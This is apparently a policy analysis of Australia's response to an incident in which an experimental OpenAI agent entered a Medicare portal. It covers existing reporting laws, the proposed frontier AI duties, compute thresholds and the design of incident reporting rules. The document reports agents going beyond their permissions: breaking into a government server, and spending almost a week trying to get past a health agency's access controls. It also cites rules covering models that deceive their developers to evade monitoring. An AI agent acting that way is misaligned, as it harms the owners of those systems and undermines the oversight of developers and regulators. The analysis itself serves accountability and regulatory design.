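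None of this is in operation yet. Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that the law will take effect in a year. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the draft released in September, would take effect 12 months after Royal Assent, the final step in making an Act, and would repeal the existing industry codes and standards at the same time. DIGI, an industry group for internet companies, complained that the law was too vague for businesses to know how to comply.

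The digital duty of care would not have covered the Medicare incident even if it had started earlier. The agent ran on an internal model, so there was no online service to which the duty could apply. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* also describes a duty to protect users from seriously harmful material and conduct, and an agent that runs commands on a government server does not expose users to either. A University of Technology Sydney commentary on the September draft (UTS, 2026) argued that the draft's idea of a "safe online environment" was too narrow to cover even risks to elections or media freedom. Dangerous capabilities that emerge in training fall even further outside it.

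The law places demanding obligations on large foreign technology companies, with penalties far above those for failing to file an infrastructure or ransomware report. This weakens one objection to AI reporting duties, that Australia can't impose such obligations on these companies, but it doesn't show that Australia can collect the penalties.

A much smaller transparency rule starts on 10 December 2026 under changes to the Privacy Act. It covers organisations that use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Their privacy policies will have to describe the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. A lender that uses software to reject applications would probably have to do this. The rule doesn't require a report to any regulator, and the Medicare agent wasn't making decisions about anyone.

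### Who thought existing law was enough

Ten months before the agent entered the portal, the AI Legislation Stress Test identified unauthorised actions by AI agents as a gap in Australian law. Its lead author was Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, a policy charity. The project surveyed 64 people about five threats from general-purpose AI. The project's press release, EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), describes the respondents as experts in AI and public policy from top universities, law firms and AI labs, but does not explain how the organisers chose them.

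The experts assessed how likely each threat was to cause harm in Australia within five years, how serious the harm would be, and whether current government measures were adequate. They rated four of the five threats as at least a "realistic probability", and the vast majority found current law inadequate for each of the five. The share was 80 per cent for unauthorised agent actions and 86 per cent for misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to a chart published with the release by Australians for AI Safety (2025). Eleven per cent thought the measures on unauthorised agent actions were adequate.

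The release describes an agent that a user gives one goal but that also pursues others on its own. It might commit crimes without anyone holding its creator responsible. This is close to what happened in June, except that OpenAI was both the creator and the user. Alexander Saeri, a researcher at MIT FutureTech who contributed to the report, warned that developers were building autonomous systems without the means to manage "containment failures".

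The experts' top priority was a different threat, that AI models would give people access to dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks or bioweapons. They rated the likely consequences as "severe", defined as 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in economic harm. Forty-two per cent of them expected worse consequences unless the government regulated effectively.

These percentages deserve limited weight. Good Ancestors, a charity, says in *Horizon 2* (2025), its submission to the Department of Home Affairs, that it helps to organise Australians for AI Safety, so the survey came from people already campaigning on the issue. Experts who worry about AI are more likely to accept an invitation from such a group. If all 64 answered, 80 per cent is about 51 people. Expertise in AI doesn't necessarily bring knowledge of critical infrastructure law, and the death tolls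 are judgements about events with little precedent. The survey shows that a number of informed people saw a gap, but not how widely other experts agreed.

A real incident now provides better evidence about agents than the survey does. A developer's own system carried out an intrusion, and the reporting laws do not cover intrusions of that kind. The incident does not similarly support the estimates of severity, because the known damage was minor.

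The government chose to rely on existing law in its National AI Plan. Treasurer Jim Chalmers had earlier promised a gap analysis to see whether existing legislation was enough or Australia needed "one overarching bill", according to AAP's *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources could cite some evidence for relying on existing law, including a Treasury review that found consumers had the same protections for AI products as for any others.

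Academic critics were unconvinced. *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, a commentary from ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, counted at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory policies on government use of AI alone. It found almost no test cases in areas such as negligence and consumer law, so neither side could be sure how much the existing laws covered.

The two sides disagreed less than the argument over an AI Act suggested. Sadler agreed that the medical regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator should handle AI in aircraft. He complained that nobody was responsible for general-purpose models, and the Medicare incident supports him on reporting. The plan relied on existing regulators to identify gaps in the law and report them to the AI Safety Institute, but no regulator knew about the intrusion, and no law required the company that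 knew about it to tell a regulator.

### The laws compared

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who must act, and when | Why it missed the Medicare incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifiable Data Breaches scheme | Unauthorised access to personal information, with serious harm likely | The holder of the information, with 30 days to assess a suspected breach | No personal records in the portal; an intruder is not the holder |
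| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | A cyber incident affecting a critical asset | The asset's responsible entity, within 12 or 72 hours | Most federal assets excluded; the duty is the victim's |
| Cyber Security Act, ransomware rule | Payment to an extorter | The affected business, within 72 hours | No demand or payment; government bodies excluded |
| Digital Duty of Care | Offering an online service that could expose users to harm | The service provider, through yearly risk assessments and notice before risky changes | Not yet in operation; internal models and intrusions fall outside it |
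| Automated decision rules | Using personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people | The organisation using the program, in its privacy policy from 10 December 2026 | No decision about a person; no report to government |

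## The proposed duties and which companies they would cover

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government proposed legal duties for the companies that build frontier AI. The duties would apply while a model is still in development, which is when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. A new regulator would enforce the duties. The government did not settle which companies would have to comply. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis published the next day, notes that the announcement also included no draft legislation or start date.

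### The six duties

The duties would be part of the Australian AI Standards, which the government plans to take to Parliament in 2027. Ministers have described each duty in about one line. The middle column below is an estimate of what the duties would mean in practice, based on the 2024 guardrails and what went wrong in June.

| Duty | What a company would probably have to do | What ministers have yet to settle |
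|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls across all stages of development and deployment | Contain agents during training and testing, monitor what they do, and protect the model from theft | How strong the controls must be |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Test for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and act on the results | What counts as a "serious" risk |
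| Allow independent evaluation | Give outside testers access to the model | How much access, and how to protect trade secrets |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | Report soon after discovering an incident | What counts as an incident, and how soon is "rapidly" |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | State publicly which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk | Whether the regulator can penalise a company for breaking its own framework |
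| Respond to updated standards and rules | Change its practices as the rules change | Who can change the rules, and how |

The words "all stages of development" matter most for a case like the Medicare intrusion, because they would extend the proposed security duty to a model that only the developer's staff use, which the Digital Duty of Care would not cover. The security duty could also prevent such an intrusion, which a reporting rule can't do. If the law had already required OpenAI to block live internet access in the research environments concerned, as the company has since done, the agent might never have reached the portal.

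The sixth duty would bind companies to rules that nobody has written yet. This makes sense because AI changes faster than Parliament can amend an Act, but it means companies can't tell in advance what they will have to do. If the later rules are regulations, either House of Parliament can usually disallow them, but if they are agency guidance, they will be under less political control and probably have less legal force.

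The list is shorter than the one the government shelved in 2025. It omits the ninth guardrail's requirements to disclose certain large training runs and to give authorities technical records on request. Piper Alderman also notes that the announcement does not mention disclosing training data, which the industry department had raised earlier. The eventual bill may include some of these measures, but the plan as announced would not routinely notify officials when a company starts training a more capable model.

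### A regulator with penalties and an institute with testers

The government wants the new regulator to enforce the duties and impose "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute to supply technical expertise. ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* cites officials as saying the institute would independently assess models, while HeadTopics reports that the regulator would do this. The officials' account fits better with the government's April statement that the institute would not be a regulator, but only the bill can confirm which account is right.

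There is a case for keeping the institute separate from the regulator. Companies may be franker with testers who can't fine them, and the institute has so far relied on their cooperation. But the regulator would then need the institute's findings to build its own cases, so the law would have to state when the institute must share them. Companies would have less reason to be frank if the institute shared everything, but if it shared nothing, the regulator could be late to learn about a dangerous model.

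Staffing may be harder than the legal design. The Australian Computer Society (ACS), which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test these models and investigate serious incidents. The institute receives about A$7.5 million a year under the National AI Plan. In October, OpenAI was spending at least that much about every two weeks just to search its own records for past incidents. An evaluator doesn't need to match a developer's budget, but with a gap this large it would depend heavily on the developer for computing power, logs and explanations.

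### What the Rapid Review recommended

The government accepted all 18 of the Rapid Review's recommendations and released them on the same day as the six duties. The *Terms of Reference*, issued in September by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), had set five topics: reporting requirements, governance within government, the obligations of AI firms, the adequacy of existing law, and the security of agencies' own networks. The department ran the review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, which had failed to notice the intrusion. This gave the reviewers direct knowledge of the events, but it also meant that Services Australia helped to judge its own performance.

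The third recommendation is to "consider" mandatory AI safety reporting with a time limit. Its wording, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), covers misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. This is broader than any current Australian reporting law, because a model can misbehave without breaking into anything. The fourth recommendation is to add near misses and explore legal protections for developers who disclose them.

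The eighth recommendation is that the Attorney-General's Department consider criminal law options, including penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

HeadTopics reports that Marles called engagement with frontier developers one of the review's central recommendations. It also mentions changes aimed at government agencies' own vulnerabilities.

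Because these recommendations are only to "consider" an offence, the government can accept them and still decide against creating one. Some press reports missed this distinction, including Mayger (2026), *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, which said the review had recommended creating the offence. The government went further than the review on reporting by promising to make notification mandatory, but it made no equivalent promise on criminal law.

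Marles said the review had made clear that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections". Readers can't confirm this from the published recommendations, because the government has withheld the findings behind them. There is also evidence against it, including the Medicare intrusion itself. ACS reports that in October the government took several websites offline for urgent repairs after security researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a widely used programming language. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said that the time between a vulnerability being detected and being exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that figure is right, agencies would need to repair their systems within hours, and duties on AI companies would do little to help them do so.

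### The committee, from letter to final report

The Joint Select Committee sent its early advice before the government had announced anything. On 12 October, six days after OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence, its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, signed a letter to Albanese. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays an ABC report, the committee proposed that frontier developers that deploy models or agents in Australia track incidents, report them promptly and meet clear deadlines. It also wanted to place independent experts inside the leading companies and to monitor the risk of people using AI to develop biological weapons.

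The letter also proposed an immediate review of the protections on official data. Another proposal would give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. A company could avoid that condition by training elsewhere, as frontier companies mostly do now. The government wants to attract such training partly because it expects to gain "access and influence", so it would have to judge how much access it can demand without deterring companies. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) adds that the committee wanted an ongoing parliamentary inquiry that could review new regulation quickly.

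The government says its November plan is in line with this advice, and Piper Alderman found that each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in the committee's letter. However, The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government vetted the letter, and one senator's concern about interference. If officials did shape the text, its match with the government's plan is weaker evidence that an independent inquiry reached the same view.

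The final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, came out in late November, about two weeks after the government's announcement. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* was reporting on it by 24 November. It has 46 recommendations, and it goes well beyond the government's plan, which suggests that ministers did not dictate it. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) sets out the main ones:

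- a "proportionate, risk-based framework" for AI systems in general, with penalties
- for frontier companies, active monitoring of risks, reporting deadlines, and independent evaluation and auditing
- more money for the AI Safety Institute and a standing parliamentary committee on AI
- licences for large data centres and other AI infrastructure
- payment for Australian creators whose work companies use to train models in Australia, and transparency about training data
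- early access to models for Australian agencies where frontier training takes place in the country

Senator Pocock dissented on copyright, arguing that AI companies should have to ask permission before using a work and that copyright law should not change for three years while the authorities enforce the existing protections. In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, the Australian Academy of Science welcomed the committee's interest in reserving some data centre capacity for public use but said the committee's report lacked concrete solutions. The academy proposes a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators.

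The government, the review and the committee all favour incident reporting, but they differ on how to treat companies that report. The committee would extend limited-use protection, so that regulators could not base penalties on information a company had to hand over. The review recommended exploring something similar, and the government accepted that recommendation, although its six duties don't mention such protection. The committee's report is also the broadest in scope, with a framework that would cover all kinds of AI systems, while the government's six duties would apply only to frontier companies.

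None of this had changed the law by 2 December, when Piper Alderman reviewed the committee's report. ACS expects the government to publish more detail on the standards by the end of 2026.

### Who counts as a frontier AI company

The government says the duties will apply to all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia. It describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". This is too imprecise for a company to tell whether the law applies to it. It is also relative, so a model that is still just as dangerous could fall outside the definition when a rival releases a better one.

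Albanese called Australia "a first mover in this space", according to The Straits Times. On frontier duties it is not. The European Union and California already have such rules in force, and New York's start on 1 January 2027. Their laws show how legislators elsewhere have drawn the line:

| Law | Computing power used in training | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its capabilities and its number of users |
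| California's SB 53 | A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above US$500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above US$500 million |

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training data is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Developers can therefore estimate training compute, the total number of operations, as roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

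Take a model with 500 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for any one token, and 30 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nine times the European threshold and 10 per cent below the American ones, so the model would face the EU's heavier duties but would not count as a frontier model in California. If Australia copied one of these thresholds, whether a company with this model had any duties here would depend on which one it chose.

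Legislators like compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. That could give a regulator some idea of which models to watch before they are built, which was the reasoning behind the 2024 guardrail on training runs. Compute is also a number, so it is clearer than a term like "cutting edge". But the developer holds the figures, and an outsider can't easily check them.

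### What a compute threshold leaves out

The formula covers only the first phase of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six more. For the model above, that comes to 4 × 10¹² operations per token, so the total would reach 10²⁶ after about 2.5 trillion tokens of attempts. California counts the developer's later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards its threshold, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it months later. An Australian law that counted only the first phase would not cover such a model, even though developers teach models to act as agents in the later phase.

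Compute is also a rough guide to what a model can do. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can gain much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. The Medicare intrusion may not have required a particularly advanced model, given that Marles compared it to climbing a low fence. OpenAI described the model only as experimental and internal, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have met any particular threshold.

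Adapted models raise a separate problem, because the company that changes a model may not be the one that trained it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the change used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing a model's safety training can take a tiny fraction of that, so if Australia adopted the European approach, a company could make a model much more dangerous without taking on any of the developer's duties.

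This matters most for open-weight models. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an article on the 2025 expert survey by Good Ancestors, lists five threats, one of which is that people modify such models to remove safety measures or add dangerous capabilities. The original developer may be well above the threshold, but it can't monitor copies on other people's computers or report what they do. It may also have no office or customers in Australia, in which case it is unclear whether it "operates" in the country. The committee also wants Australians to build local capability by adapting open-weight models, but a careless definition could make a university that fine-tunes one a frontier AI company.

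### Capability, revenue and users

Piper Alderman lists capability and revenue among the other tests the government could choose. A capability test would cover models that can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. This test comes closest to the law's purpose, and it would also cover efficient small models that a compute test misses. But somebody has to test a model before knowing whether the law applies, and a developer that does little testing would find few dangerous capabilities. A capability test therefore needs a second rule that requires companies to test their models.

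Revenue is much easier to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. California uses it to exempt small developers from the heavier duties. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded start-up can train a powerful model before it has sold anything, and a large software company can earn billions without training one.

The number of users is a reasonable measure of how many people a faulty product could harm. The EU Act, for example, presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But a test based only on user numbers would have left out the model that entered the Medicare portal, because it had no outside users.

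A combination would work better than any one of these. A compute threshold can identify early which companies to cover, and the regulator can have the power to add a company whose models prove dangerous despite falling below it. Whether the duties should attach to the model or to the company has had less attention. If they attach to the model, OpenAI might have to report a break-in by one of its agents but not by another, depending on how much computing power went into each. Duties attached to the company would cover every agent it runs, including experimental ones. This is the better choice for incident reporting, since the server's owner suffers the same intrusion whichever agent is responsible. Evaluation is expensive, so it makes more sense to require it only for the most capable models.

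### Harm from ordinary AI

A law limited to frontier companies would do little for people when an automated system rejects their job application, cuts off their welfare payment or overcharges them for insurance. The software may be simple, and an employer or insurer, not a frontier developer, decides how to use it. The 2024 guardrails would have covered many such systems, as would the economy-wide law that the Parliament of Australia committee proposed that year. The November plan contains no equivalent. Piper Alderman tells business readers that most Australian organisations will fall outside the plan.

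Australia has good reason to take this objection seriously. From 2015, the federal agency now called Services Australia ran Robodebt, a scheme that used automated income averaging to demand money from welfare recipients. A royal commission reported on it in 2023. The scheme used no AI model, but it raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people. The known harm from the OpenAI agent is far smaller.

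The usual reply is that regulators who know a sector are better placed to deal with AI in it, such as a discrimination authority for hiring or a financial regulator for insurance. The Productivity Commission took this position in its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, which recommends applying existing laws first and adding rules for a specific technology only as a last resort. The commission feared that poorly designed rules would slow the adoption of AI, which it thought would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over a decade, though it called the estimate highly uncertain. Another argument for separate laws is that an employer using a screening tool has no training run to secure and no dangerous capabilities to test for, so most of the six duties would make no sense for it.

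This is a good argument about who should regulate, but it assumes that sector regulators have adequate rules and use them. The National AI Plan pointed to reviews of AI in health care and medical devices. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* describes a consultation on further privacy reform and a plan to pursue AI safety at work through an existing three-way forum. None of these processes yet gives a rejected job applicant a new right. Robodebt ran for years even though it was unlawful under existing law.

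The two approaches are compatible, and the committee's report combines them. It makes proposals for frontier companies as well as recommendations on government decision-making, workplace monitoring and chatbots that give legal or financial advice. Duties on frontier companies could also help the sector regulators. An insurer that assesses claims with a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't inspect how the developer trained or tested it, and neither can the insurer's regulator. Published frameworks and independent evaluations would give both something to check the insurer's system against.

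## How an incident reporting rule would work

Frontier AI companies may soon have to tell the Australian government about incidents, but nobody has written the rule yet. Ministers promise "rapid" notice, CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes a duty to report "immediately", and the Rapid Review suggested "time-bound" reporting without setting a deadline. The government's plans already included incident reporting before the Medicare breach became public. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) says on 18 September, the day before news of the breach reached the prime minister's office, that the proposed national standards covered frontier AI safety, including reports of "rogue AI" incidents.

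### What counts as an incident or a near miss

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that researchers had not agreed on a definition of an incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition covers both harmful events and near misses, but the paper does not claim that a regulator could apply it as it stands.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on severe harm. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

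- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

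A cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight can pose a catastrophic risk, but only if it risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than US$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An agent that reads files on a statistics server falls far below this threshold.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition in its RAISE Act. It included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments replaced this with a definition close to California's. Under the earlier wording, it would at least have been unclear whether the Medicare intrusion was such evidence.

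The Rapid Review's third recommendation goes much further and covers misaligned behaviour in general. Taken literally, this is too broad. A model that writes 200 words when its user asked for 100 has departed from the user's intent. A company that runs billions of agent tasks would have to report an enormous number of such cases, and officials could easily miss the one report about a government server.

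A narrower test is whether an agent gained, or may have gained, unauthorised access to someone else's system. The Medicare portal case clearly meets this test, which doesn't require proof of harm. The Victorian health case, in which a model used an exposed access key, is harder because whether the access was authorised depends on the agency's policies, which OpenAI may not have known. A duty to report possible unauthorised access would let the agency decide whether the access was authorised. If the duty covered only confirmed cases, the company would have to interpret another organisation's rules before telling it anything.

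OpenAI's agents reportedly spent almost a week trying to get past the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's controls, without success, which is a good example of a near miss. If the law covered only successful intrusions, the institute might never learn of the attempts, and the developer could dismiss a serious failure of its own controls. A separate report for every failed request would be useless, but one report could cover the whole episode and give the number of agents, the methods they tried and the dates.

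The government has not said whether the June intrusion would have breached the proposed laws. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Albanese did not directly answer when asked.

### Events in training and internal testing

The proposed Australian security duty covers "all stages of development", but ministers have not said the same of the reporting duty. According to UA.News, the committee's October letter would apply the reporting duty to frontier developers that deploy models and agents in Australia. OpenAI sells services to Australians, so it would probably count as one. But if the law covered only incidents involving agents the company had deployed in Australia, OpenAI would not have to report an incident involving an experimental agent it was running for its own research.

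California's law avoids this gap by covering models that the developer uses only internally, and the report form must include a question on whether the incident was associated with internal use. The UK parliament is considering the same problem. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes a report listing ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, and insufficient controls on training, testing and internal deployment. The select committee wants new safeguards to apply during development as well as after release.

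It makes sense to exempt some testing, because developers deliberately ask models to attack mock servers to measure the danger. A successful attack on a mock server is a test result, but it becomes an incident if the model gets out of the test environment or reaches a real system. California makes a similar distinction in its deception category. The exemption should depend on what the model reached, since a company can call almost any internal activity an evaluation.

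### What starts the deadline

A reporting deadline could run from the event, from the company's first suspicion or from confirmed discovery. A deadline that runs from the event would often be impossible to meet. A 72-hour limit starting on 19 June would have expired on 22 June, seven weeks before OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion. Penalising a company for missing such a deadline would amount to penalising it for poor monitoring, which the security duty could address more directly.

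A deadline that starts when the company confirms an incident has the opposite weakness, because the company decides when to confirm it. If "discovery" meant the end of an investigation, OpenAI could argue that the email it sent after 30 days of checking was on time.

New York's law has a better test, which starts the deadline when the developer learns of the incident or of facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, so it would probably have met that test by then, and may have met it earlier. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report citing the BBC, says OpenAI found the breach during a check for misaligned model activity. Such a check can flag a suspicious run days before anyone works out which server the agent entered.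 To establish when the deadline started, a regulator would need to know when the first alert was raised and when a person first read it.

The law would also have to specify whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting deadline. According to OpenAI, its security team knew about the breach for weeks before Altman did. If the deadline started only when senior executives found out, a company could delay its reports by passing information up slowly. The security team's knowledge should be enough to start the deadline.

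### How long the company should have

A short reporting deadline gives the victim more time to act but leaves the company less time to get the facts right. In the Medicare case, Services Australia did not confirm the weakness in its portal until 15 September, five weeks after OpenAI found the intrusion. Anyone else who discovered the weakness could have used it in the meantime.

Early reports do contain mistakes, as OpenAI's did about credentials. The simplest answer is to require more than one report. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, the developer sends a first report within days, an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. A company can then say on the third day that it doesn't know whether the agent took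 any passwords, and correct the record later without breaking the rule.

This largely answers OpenAI's reason for waiting. OpenAI could still argue that a very short deadline pulls security staff away from stopping an ongoing attack, but a phone call takes a few minutes and the written account can follow.

### Who receives the report

OpenAI's email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and Services Australia took four days to alert the Australian Signals Directorate. The government now plans to clarify how agencies should escalate such reports, according to HeadTopics. Știrile ProTV reported that Altman admitted to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its "protocols". According to The Insider, a Russian outlet relaying the ABC, assistant minister Andrew Charlton said reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on these counts.

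A single national contact point, staffed at all hours, would keep reports from going to the wrong inbox. It would need its own duty to pass each report on, because the next victim could be a state agency, a hospital or a private company.

The developer should also notify the victim directly, which none of the foreign rules compared below requires. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments or the owner of the server. Even if the Medicare intrusion had been reportable in California, Services Australia might not have learned of it from the report.

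Which body should run the contact point depends partly on how the information can be used afterwards. The Signals Directorate can respond to an intrusion and already receives cyber reports, but it has less reason to deal with a model that deceived its developer without affecting anyone's network. The AI Safety Institute would understand that case better. The proposed regulator would have to enforce the deadline, so it would need to know at least when each report arrived.

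### What the report must contain

California requires a report to give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. That is enough for a regulator to open a file, but an affected agency would need more to secure its server. On the first day, Services Australia needed to know which machine the agent had entered and when, how it got in, what it had read, and whether it still had access. The agency also needed a list of the files the agent had written, because it might have to remove them.

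Reports under the EU code cover more, including the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, what the company has done in response and a root cause analysis. They also cover patterns in the company's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Such data could have linked the failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare to the successful one at Medicare.

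Agents raise further questions because they act through tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators trying to explain an agent's behaviour need logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. The paper separates what should go in the report from what developers should keep and hand over on request. This is useful because a first report can be a page long if the company has to preserve the full logs, which an investigator can later check it against. Without a duty to preserve them, a company could meet every reporting deadline and still delete the evidence in a routine clean-up. The EU code has companies keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

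In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, says evaluations should examine how agents pursue a task as well as whether they complete it. Incident reports should also cover both, because a report of the result alone might have recorded the Medicare agent's search for spending figures as a success.

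### What happens next, and what the public learns

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, but the law does not require it to investigate each one. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems require the provider to investigate without delay. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. An Australian law would need a similar rule, with an exception for emergencies so that a company could shut down an agent that is still attacking someone.

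Publication can wait until the victim has repaired the weakness, because publishing earlier would alert other attackers to it. From 2027 California will publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated incidents, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Readers may still guess which company a summary describes, because there are so few frontier companies. The public also learns little from such a report. For serious cases, it would be better to publish an account that names the company once the danger has passed, leaving out technical details that could help an attacker.

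### The foreign rules compared

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, as listed above | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public safety or law enforcement body in urgent cases | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised annual summary |
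| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours from learning of it or having a reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly follows California; the office reports annually |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system on the EU market | Generally 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
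| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As above |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | From awareness of the model's involvement: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under Article 55 | As above |

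The EU has not resolved a mismatch between its definition of a serious incident, which refers to AI systems, and Article 55, which is about models. The AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on the system-based wording could defeat the purpose of the reporting duty, and that courts should read it in light of its aims and context. The paper cites the code, which independent experts helped to write, in support.

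The argument is reasonable, but a company facing a penalty would argue the opposite. The code also lists cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not include as a separate category. Australia can avoid this dispute by writing a definition for models and agents from the start.

### The Medicare dates under each rule

The dates below show when notice would have been due if the event had been reportable and, for New York, if the law had already started. They are based on the assumption that OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August.

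| Rule | Notice due | Would the Medicare event have counted? |
|---|---|---|
| California | 26 August | Almost certainly not: nobody died or suffered injury, the harm was not catastrophic, and nothing suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI |
| New York | 14 August | Almost certainly not, for the same reasons |
| EU, Article 73 | 26 August at the latest | No: the agent was not a high-risk system on the EU market |
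| EU, Article 55 | No fixed date | Doubtful: the model was internal, the known harm was slight, and it occurred outside the EU |
| EU code | 16 August | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach, but with the same doubts |

OpenAI sent its email on 10 September, so it would have missed every fixed deadline by between 15 and 27 days. But even the rule with the shortest deadline might not have required a report. A deadline is irrelevant if the rule's definition of an incident excludes the event, and the ministers give this too little attention when they emphasise speed.

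The EU entries are the least certain. European Commission guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its first large training run and including later development. If OpenAI's experimental model was developed from one it had already released in Europe, the company's European duties might extend to it. OpenAI has not said enough about the model for outsiders to tell. Even if those duties applied, it would be unclear whether an intrusion into an Australian server was serious enough, or closely enough connected to the EU, to count.

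Australia could get a better result by combining parts of these laws. Under a rule with New York's deadline and a definition of incidents based on unauthorised access, notice of the Medicare intrusion would have been due on 14 August. OpenAI's later report on the fire statistics came two days after it became aware of the access, which would have met New York's deadline.

### How limited-use protection works

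A company may hesitate to report if its own words could become the main evidence against it. Limited-use protection is meant to reduce that fear. Australia has had a version for cyber incidents since late 2024, and it works roughly like this:

1. An organisation voluntarily tells the Australian Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator about an incident.
2. The authorities use the information to help the organisation, limit the damage, warn others and brief ministers.
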